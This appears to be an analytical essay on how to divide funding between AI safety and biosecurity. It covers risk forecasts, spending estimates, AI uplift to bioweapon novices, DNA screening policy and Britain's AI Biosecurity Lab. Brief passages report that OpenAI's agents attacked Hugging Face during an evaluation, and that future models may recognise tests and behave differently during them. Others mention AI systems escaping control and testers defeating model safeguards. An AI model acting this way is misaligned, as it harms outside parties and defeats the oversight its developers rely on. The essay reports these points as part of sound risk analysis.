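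This record is a good reason to raise the lower estimates of AI risk, since forecasters think rapid progress makes a catastrophe more likely. But it doesn't justify the highest estimates. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 1% even when they assumed AGI by 2070. A forecaster who is badly wrong about when AI will become powerful could still be right that people will keep it under control.

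Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years. The philosopher Carissa Véliz suspects that superforecasters are closer to the truth than more alarmed forecasters, but she says in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that estimates vary so widely because "we are clueless". Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel and values its work on AI progress, but he and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that current estimates of extinction risk are no more rigorous than those of 2024.

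These figures are also hard to use for setting a budget. Williams points out that the tournament's forecasters were asked for the probability of each disaster after taking everything into account, including whatever governments might do to prevent it. A forecaster who expects strict AI rules and good vaccines will therefore give low figures for both AI and pandemics. If a government cited those figures as a reason to do nothing, it would remove the protection that made them low.

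## Where money and attention go, and what more would buy

A funder dividing a budget needs forecasts of risk and figures for what others already spend. For AI safety, even spending figures from two years ago are misleading. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) estimates worldwide spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, yet one funder alone committed $168 million that year.

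### What each field spends

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic backer of AI safety and also supports biosecurity. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes its commitments in both fields.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

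Grantees will spend some of this money in later years. One recent grant gives Redwood Research, a technical AI safety group, more than $70 million over two years.

*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists eleven philanthropic funders, whose giving adds up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses. The $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, for example, comes from doubling its total for the first half of the year. The total for all funders also counts some money twice because they give through one another.

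Governments spend much less. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million for 2025/26 and will get £60 million a year until 2030, according to the science ministry's research plans (DSIT, 2025). CAISI, its American counterpart, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as each of the two previous years. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The administration has asked for $28 million for 2027, according to NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026).

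The least certain figure is what AI companies themselves spend on safety. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* guesses $400–700 million for 2025. I put little trust in that estimate because the same source's figure for philanthropy that year is well below what Coefficient Giving alone reports. The company estimate also includes training models on human feedback, much of which is product development. Publication counts are not a good substitute. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* counts carefully, but its author admits that the count has a dubious connection to the effort that matters.

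Together these sources suggest that AI safety spending will be about $2.5 billion in 2026, if company spending is still near its 2025 level. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) cites a projection of $2.52 trillion for all AI spending worldwide this year, about a thousand times as much. Because that total covers far more than building data centres, investment in more powerful AI is a closer comparison. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts that investment at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If it were $500 billion, safety spending would equal about 0.5% of it.

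Governments, too, spend more on promoting AI than on making it safe. The AI Security Institute's £240 million over four years is 12% of the £2 billion Britain has set aside for its AI Opportunities Action Plan (Civil Service World's *Spending Review*).

For biosecurity, the total depends almost entirely on what counts. 80,000 Hours gives these figures:

- about $130 billion for all work on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks in 2024, mostly from governments
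- $1–10 billion if each programme counts only as far as it would help in a catastrophic pandemic, in the judgement of the biosecurity expert Greg Lewis
- probably under $100 million for the measures that seem most effective against the worst cases

The largest figure is at least 1,300 times the smallest, which may already be out of date because Coefficient Giving has committed over $150 million to biosecurity this year. 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* gives another figure, $1–2 billion a year for preventing engineered pandemics.

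### From COVID-19 to AI

COVID-19 probably killed over 20 million people and cost the world economy more than $10 trillion. Governments responded by setting a 100-day goal for developing vaccines and starting talks on a pandemic treaty, but by 2026 the US administration was proposing deep cuts to disease surveillance.

In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh lists SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika as warnings before COVID-19, yet in early 2020 many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and tests. He blames what he calls a political economy of attention. A voter gains almost nothing from studying a global danger that one vote can't change, and even altruistic politicians face pressure to deal with problems that are immediate, local and visible.

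Attention to AI risk grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023 (Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*), so its giving will have grown more than twentyfold in three years. The workforce has grown more slowly, and McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it rose from the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Official risk assessments, such as the one RAND prepared for the US government in 2024, now cover AI as well as pandemics.

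80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016. In April 2025 it decided to focus on the transition to AGI, and it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI. Two months later it placed AI-enabled seizures of power near the top of its list because the field was so neglected (80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025)). Its current guide still ranks engineered pandemics among the three most pressing problems, alongside loss of control and concentration of power, and calls the three "nearly tied".

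The agreement between 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent organisations would be. Coefficient Giving has been the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, which also draws on Coefficient Giving's advice when ranking problems.

Public concern has followed a different order. In a 2019 poll of more than 10,000 people aged 18 to 25 in 22 countries, 41% named climate change as one of the world's most important issues, more than any other issue. In another survey, three-quarters of Americans expected climate change to cause human extinction eventually, though 80,000 Hours points out that the scientific consensus doesn't suggest this. The 2019 poll predates COVID-19 and ChatGPT, so it can't show how people now rank pandemics against AI. But these answers are a good reason not to divide a budget according to public concern.

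### Do the two fields compete?

Public spending on disease outbreaks is so much larger than public spending on AI-specific measures that the two hardly compete for money. If Congress closed CAISI and spent its $10 million on outbreaks, world spending on outbreaks would rise by less than 0.01%. Moving 1% of outbreak spending to AI-specific measures would provide more than ten times the combined budgets of CAISI and the British institute.

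Pandemic work is losing money, but mainly to causes other than AI safety. Nishtar, who heads the vaccine alliance Gavi, writes that donor governments are slashing foreign aid in favour of traditional defence. She argues that AI strengthens the case for more pandemic funding because it may make engineered diseases easier to develop. In the United States, the White House has pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, while overall federal research funding is due to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If that reduces biology funding, the cause will be enthusiasm for AI rather than spending on AI safety.

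AI safety could most plausibly displace biosecurity in philanthropy, where one organisation often funds both fields. Biosecurity made up 15% of Coefficient Giving's combined commitments to the two fields in 2024 and 16% in 2025. Its share will be about 13% in 2026 even if Coefficient Giving makes no more biosecurity grants this year. Coefficient Giving is also expanding its global health work, and GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announces a new commitment from Coefficient Giving.

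Both fields have grown, but biosecurity might have grown faster without competition from AI. Still, money doesn't seem to be the main limit. Coefficient Giving says its biggest constraint is its own staff time. The AI boom may also create new donors, as Berger (2026) expects in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI, already includes biosecurity in its programme on AI resilience.

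AI safety competes for researchers mainly with AI companies rather than with pandemic preparedness, because virologists and machine-learning researchers can rarely do each other's jobs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the experts needed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could easily earn more in the private sector. Coefficient Giving is encouraging the groups it funds to pay higher salaries.

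AI work and biosecurity compete more directly for people who can start organisations, run projects or write policy. 80,000 Hours says biosecurity most needs these skills, along with engineering, and that people don't have to be biologists to help. Its shift towards AGI could therefore draw some of these people away from biosecurity. The effect may be modest, because 80,000 Hours still recommends biosecurity and advises people to weigh their own skills heavily.

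Health departments usually handle pandemics, while science or commerce departments handle AI. Both issues compete for the attention of presidents, prime ministers and their security advisers, who can deal with only a few unfamiliar dangers at once.

Attention from political leaders doesn't always strengthen the government's AI experts. CAISI had only a minor role when the Trump administration blocked two Anthropic models and delayed one of OpenAI's, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The White House had removed CAISI's new head after four days, and in June it stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. A larger budget would pay for more tests, but nobody in government would have to act on the results. In Britain, by contrast, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

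Interest in AI safety may be as short-lived as interest in pandemics. Obernolte argued for CAISI at a hearing in July 2026, in the same week that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. After a few years without such an incident, the same request could be much harder to win support for.

### What each field can show for its money

Pandemic tools have produced measurable results, from the eradication of smallpox to the early detection of measles in Oregon's sewage, and each new outbreak tests them again. Gavi's First Response Fund, created to pay for vaccines quickly in an emergency, has helped deliver mpox vaccines in Africa.

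Many measures of AI safety describe what companies do, not how safe their systems are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. The index appeared in July, the same month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Good testing practices may still reduce risk, but a high grade for them is weak evidence that a company can control its systems.

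Some results are more direct, such as the vulnerabilities the British institute found in several recent models. OpenAI and Anthropic list these in their safety documents and have a chance to fix them. Researchers can also measure how often safeguards fail. In a 2025 experiment that 80,000 Hours describes, human testers got past the safeguards of leading models in every case. If later models resisted similar attempts, that would be progress against misuse.

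Pandemic and AI researchers cannot test their methods on the events they most want to prevent. Pandemic researchers have to extrapolate from ordinary outbreaks to a disease designed to defeat medical defences. This is fairly easy for clean air and respirators, because a filter works in much the same way whatever the pathogen. AI researchers have to extrapolate from current systems to more capable ones that may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Their evidence of progress is therefore weaker, but this does not show that progress is impossible.

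Estimates of what AI safety work achieves are correspondingly rough. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, finds it plausible that 10,000 people could lower the risks from AI by 1%, which would save 80 million lives, or 8,000 per person. He thinks someone who donated to global health throughout their career would save about a twentieth as many. But the 80 million figure is right only if 1% means one percentage point. If the risk is 10% and the 10,000 people cut it by a hundredth, to 9.9%, they save 800 lives each, only twice as many as the donor.

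### What another $10 million would buy

A simple model applies the questions of scale, tractability and neglectedness to both fields:

risk removed by an extra dollar = risk × responsiveness / current spending

Responsiveness, which measures tractability, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

Suppose the risk of extinction by 2100 is 3% from AI and 1% from disease, roughly the median estimates of the tournament's experts in each subject. Current spending is $2.5 billion on AI safety and $3 billion on biosecurity, near the middle of Lewis's range on a logarithmic scale. The figure for responsiveness, 0.05% in both fields, is invented.

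Another $10 million raises AI spending by 0.4% and removes 0.02% of the AI risk, or 0.0006 percentage points. The same sum raises biosecurity spending by 0.33% and removes about 0.00017 percentage points. The money therefore removes 3.6 times as much risk when spent on AI. If risk in both fields were more or less responsive to spending by the same proportion, the amounts would change but the ratio would not.

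The table changes the other assumptions. The $200 million for worst-case biosecurity is a rough allowance for Coefficient Giving's grants and a few others.

| Assumptions | AI spending | Biosecurity spending | Better use of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $2.5 billion | $3 billion | AI, by 3.6 times |
| 80,000 Hours' upper estimates of spending | $1 billion | $10 billion | AI, by 30 times |
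| Only biosecurity aimed at the worst cases counts | $2.5 billion | $200 million | Biosecurity, by 4 times |
| The same, with superforecasters' estimates of risk | $2.5 billion | $200 million | AI, by 2.5 times |
| As in the first row, but AI money is one-fifth as effective | $2.5 billion | $3 billion | Biosecurity, by 1.4 times |

The ranking of AI and biosecurity can reverse depending on which biosecurity spending is counted, even if the risk estimates stay the same. With the experts' estimates, biosecurity ranks higher if relevant spending is below about $830 million a year. The rapid growth of AI safety funding has also weakened the argument that AI is neglected. AI's advantage is 30-fold with 80,000 Hours' older spending figures, but most of it disappears with the newer ones.

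Which figure to use depends partly on what the extra money would buy. If it went into general health budgets, it would add to an already very large sum and probably do little to prevent extinction. If it bought respirators or sequencing that can detect an unknown disease, the smaller figure of $200 million would be the better guide, though somewhat too low, because ordinary hospitals and laboratories would also help in the worst pandemic.

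AI spending needs the same scrutiny, because some of the $2.5 billion pays for work that mainly improves products, and some pays for work that won't apply to more capable systems. If only $600 million of it is relevant, AI and worst-case biosecurity are equally good uses of the next dollar.

The model also assumes that there are enough people to do the work. The figures in the third row imply that funders should keep increasing spending on worst-case biosecurity until it reaches about $830 million a year, roughly four times its assumed present level, but they would probably run out of capable people first. Coefficient Giving already sees more promising projects in the two fields than people to work on them, so a grant that trains staff or helps found an organisation may now do more than a larger grant to a group that can't hire.

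## Whether AI risk and pandemic risk are still separate problems

AI risk and pandemic risk overlap if AI makes it easier to start a pandemic on purpose, because such an attack falls under both risks and the same safeguard can reduce both. This overlap makes it harder to choose between funding AI safety and biosecurity. In a podcast from RAND (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra described three ways AI could make such an attack easier. It could help people acquire a biological weapon, get around controls on materials, or design an agent that doesn't exist in nature.

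Nobody had carried out an AI-enabled biological attack by February 2026, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* But AI could supply the skill that most would-be attackers have lacked. An article in War on the Rocks reports that Anthropic has disclosed five cases in which users hid which country they were in while asking its model for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. These cases suggest that access rules alone won't keep everyone out, though hiding a location doesn't prove that someone means harm.

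### Forecasts of how far AI raises the risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The table gives the experts' median answers, from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, and the ten-year risk each implies if the annual risk stays the same.

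| Scenario | Annual chance | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with model safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% | 4% |

Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested an OpenAI model and found that it had already matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk is now about 1.5% a year. But an expert who learned of this result might reasonably decide that the test was easier than it looked, and that passing it is weaker evidence about real attacks than they had thought.

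The encouraging 0.4% figure depends on the best models being closed, companies making their safeguards hard to defeat, and the major economies requiring DNA screening. None of these conditions is fully in place. Guerra's team found that some open-weight models are nearly as capable as the leading closed ones, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap (RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026)).

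*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result with a model that draws on past attacks as well as expert opinion. In its scenario, an AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, valued in the study at about $100 billion. On these figures, a measure that removed a tenth of the added risk would be worth $10 billion a year, even if no such epidemic could threaten human survival.

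### Do AI models help novices?

Both estimates depend on how much a model's knowledge helps someone who has never worked in a laboratory. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found that research on this question was often speculative and that the models then available posed no immediate risk. Two studies published in February 2026 give better evidence, though they seem at first to disagree.

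In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also beat experts, who had no AI, on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

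In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do biology in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal experience, mostly undergraduates, to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The tasks resembled the steps in making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

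So few people succeeded that the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The two studies are therefore compatible. In 2025 AI helped greatly with written problems and at most modestly with laboratory work.

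The laboratory result may already be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Lack of practical skill therefore only partly explains why people failed, and models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals not to rely on people's inexperience as a defence. Both articles come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation with an interest in the subject, but the finding about wrong advice is based on records from the trial.

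AI companies took precautions before these studies appeared. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Zhang and colleagues report that it did so partly because its models had helped novices with planning in the company's own trials. In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected its next models to reach its "high" risk class, meaning that they could give novices meaningful help (EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*). These classifications are voluntary, and they mean that a company could not rule out the danger, which requires much less evidence than proving it.

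### Viruses that AI has designed

The AI relevant to pandemic risk includes not only chatbots but also specialised models that biologists use to generate genetic sequences. In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that such models had helped compose complete, working genomes, and that 16 of the designs had become viruses that infect and kill bacteria (Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*). Such work can have a medical purpose. A Californian laboratory says it has given a patient an AI-made virus that attacks antibiotic-resistant bacteria (Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*).

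These viruses can't infect people, and the Stanford team excluded viruses that infect humans from the model's training data. The War on the Rocks article, written by a bioengineer, describes two other results as reassuring. Only about 5% of the designs worked, and all of those were at least 92% identical to a known virus. Turning a design into a virus also took much skilled work by hand, so a rogue AI couldn't simply order one without people noticing. However, the article predicts that the success rate will rise and that automated laboratories will become more common in the 2030s.

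### Could AI help someone end civilisation?

Kevin Esvelt, an evolutionary engineer at MIT, asked fellow biologists in September 2026 to stop asserting that nothing biological could bring down civilisation. Excerpts from his post appear on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith's blog. Esvelt accepts that most designs for a new pathogen would fail, but argues that an attacker who tries enough of them might need only one to work. He also thinks AI can combine findings from more fields than any one person has mastered. He writes that a language model has already described to him a kind of biological weapon he hadn't known was possible. Outsiders can't check this, since he has good reason not to publish the details. He doesn't think AI can design civilisation-threatening weapons yet, but he expects future systems to be able to.

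Smith also argues that, because defences take years to build, governments should prepare for what AI will be able to do when the defences are ready, not for what it can do today. He distrusts specialists' reassurances because specialists in other fields have been badly wrong. In October the mathematician Terence Tao guessed that AI might need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and AI proved it within weeks.

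Other biologists consider this danger remote. The War on the Rocks article names Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who know both AI and synthetic virus design, among those who dismiss it. It says sceptics argue that designing viruses is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best humans can do, and that making them takes more expertise than attackers could assemble. The virologist Michael Imperiale says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that producing a deadly agent is much harder than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus.

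The sceptics' experience is good evidence of how hard virus design is now, but weaker evidence of how fast AI will improve, as the experts' forecast for the virology test shows. Smith's comparison with mathematics also has limits, because a computer can check a proof, while biologists have to grow a virus to find out whether it works. Smith concedes that models trained on small amounts of biological data soon stop improving. He replies that existing data may contain much more than people have extracted, and that AI companies are buying more data and building robotic laboratories.

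The War on the Rocks article takes a position between the two. AI tools already help moderately skilled people change existing viruses, but they can't invent a wholly new one. On this view, the best protection against AI-enabled attacks is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses. That is a good guide to the next few years. If Esvelt is right about later systems, governments will also need defences that work against diseases nobody has seen.

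### Where each safeguard acts

RAND (2026) published a strategy in August with nine measures against AI-enabled attacks. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands screening of materials and customers. Two more are monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs. The last three are early warning of outbreaks, tracing an attack to its source, and rapid response. The strategy targets events at least ten times as deadly as COVID-19, or about 70 million deaths based on the official COVID-19 toll. An event that killed 70 million people would not qualify as a global catastrophe by the forecasting tournament's definition, because that is under 1% of humanity.

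The table arranges the main measures by the point at which they act. RAND discusses the difference between lone attackers and states, but the entries on cloud laboratories and natural outbreaks are judgements.

| Measure | When it acts | Lone attacker | State programme | Natural outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards and vetted access | Before there is a workable plan | May stop | Little effect | No effect |
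| Screening of DNA orders and customers | Before the attacker has materials | May stop | Little effect | No effect |
| Checks by cloud laboratories | Before experiments begin | May stop | Little effect | No effect |
| Monitoring and shared warnings | During preparation | May stop | May expose or deter | No effect |
| Outbreak detection | After release | Limits the harm | Limits the harm and may deter | Limits the harm |
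| Vaccines, masks and clean air | As the disease spreads | Limits the harm | Limits the harm and may deter | Limits the harm |

Several imperfect barriers can be effective together. Suppose, for illustration, that model safeguards, DNA screening and monitoring each stop 70% of the lone attackers who reach them. Only about three in 100 attackers would get past all three. That figure is probably too optimistic, because someone skilled enough to defeat one barrier is more likely than average to defeat the next. If a state could avoid the safeguards and the screening, monitoring alone would let through 30 attempts in 100.

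Cloud laboratories carry out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. They can check who the customer is and what the experiment is for, much as a DNA company can check an order. These checks protect little today, since skilled people still do most of the work by hand in ordinary laboratories. They will matter more if robots take over that work, because an attacker could then avoid the practical difficulties that stopped most participants in the 2025 trial.

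Smith would go further and have AI monitor every biology laboratory in the world, in a project run by the US government and American AI companies without relying on China. They probably couldn't inspect laboratories in countries that refused. RAND, by contrast, finds that several of its measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA from manufacturers. A company that screens its orders compares them with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. War on the Rocks calls this the clearest point to intervene, because the DNA is specific to a particular virus, while the other supplies are common in medicine and industry.

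On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that the standards agency NIST has verified. The machines must normally refuse any job that such software hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

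The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that suppliers serving only these customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise the policy without asking Congress.

A law could close the gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make DNA companies screen their orders and customers, whoever pays for the research. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee, and a House bill on the same subject, introduced on 31 August, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)). Neither had passed by mid-November, and both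 will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the bills and pass one law early in the next Congress.

Political support is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter in favour of compulsory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Responsible manufacturers have a commercial reason to want a law because they now compete with firms that save money by not screening. One attraction for AI companies is that most of the work falls on another industry, but that is not a reason to oppose screening.

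Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules might also spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers could adopt them to keep access to the American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Esvelt nevertheless calls current defences woefully inadequate, and the new policy will have to work against AI-designed sequences.

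### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In autumn 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which it describes as the world's first organisation dedicated to the subject. In its text, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the government promises £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from companies. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, will contribute expertise and access to their tools.

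The companies have committed AI credits rather than cash. The credits probably cost them less than the listed price, and the laboratory can use them only for work that needs AI, not to buy a ventilation system or a stockpile of masks. Even so, the public money, about $134 million, is two-thirds of the roughly $200 million that the world now spends each year on biosecurity aimed at the worst cases, though the laboratory may take several years to spend it.

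The laboratory will be an independent non-profit. It will begin by working on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, so its first projects should help against natural diseases as well as attacks. The government is providing another £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, and £120 million for the AI Security Institute (Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*). Britain is therefore funding both pandemic preparedness and AI security, but through separate organisations.

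Using AI for defence is now a common recommendation. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) devotes a chapter to promoting and protecting AI innovation for biosecurity. In 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers, made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its plan for biological defence (Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*). These recommendations don't show that defenders will gain more from AI than attackers will. Smith doubts that they will, because engineers can't redesign the human body the way they can repair software.

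### What the shared measures leave out

DNA screening and clean air would be useful if they kept an AI system that had escaped control from using biological weapons, and they could do that. But they can't restore control over the system, which could still do great harm through computer networks, money or people's trust. They also would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Rules for AI companies are equally irrelevant to preventing a natural pandemic like the 1918 influenza. Badly designed safeguards could even make natural outbreaks worse by stopping AI models from helping scientists develop a vaccine. RAND therefore favours managed access, in which approved researchers get the most powerful tools and everyone else gets restricted versions. A similar arrangement already protects the privacy of human genetic data.

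Slowing the most advanced AI might also improve biosecurity less than its supporters hope. According to War on the Rocks, the models that matter most for designing viruses are specialised tools that cost a fraction as much as the leading chatbots. A rule that applies only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a system would not cover them. Smith, however, cites a report that OpenAI's general models have become good at designing proteins. If general models overtake the specialised tools, rules for the largest developers will cover more of the biological danger. Until then, governments that want to reduce that danger have to regulate small biology models too, or rely on the later barriers.

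### How the overlap affects the ranking

In the earlier spending comparison, which assumed a 3% risk of extinction from AI and 1% from disease, the next dollar removed 3.6 times as much risk if spent on AI rather than disease. The table repeats the comparison, assuming that AI raises the extinction risk from disease in the same proportion as it raises the experts' forecasts for epidemics, with all other assumptions unchanged.

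| Effect of AI on extinction risk from disease | Better use of the next dollar |
|---|---|
| No increase beyond 1% | AI, by 3.6 times |
| Rises by a third, with safeguards and screening | AI, by 2.7 times |
| Rises about fourfold, without them | Biosecurity, by 1.2 times |

This is a large extrapolation, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is very different from one that kills everyone. The 1% estimate may also include some AI-enabled attacks, in which case the table overstates the increase. Still, faster progress in AI can be a reason to spend more on biosecurity, so a funder who moves money out of biosecurity because AI has become more dangerous may be making a mistake.

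Adding the two risks together can cause the opposite error, because some attacks may be counted twice. Suppose that half of the 1% risk from disease comes from AI-enabled attacks, and that forecasters also counted those attacks in the 3% for AI. The total is then 3.5%, not 4%. Work on loss of control can address at most 2.5 points of it, while pandemic defences can address the full 1 point. The larger risk is then at most 2.5 times the smaller one, rather than 3 times.

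A measure that reduces the risk shared by AI and pandemics should get full credit for that reduction, whichever budget funds it. In practice, both health and AI safety funders may undervalue it. DNA screening looks unimpressive to a health department because it does nothing about natural outbreaks, and to an AI safety funder because it does nothing about AI systems that escape control. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would avoid part of this problem by making the Commerce Department responsible for screening, although the department would still need the money and staff to enforce the rules.
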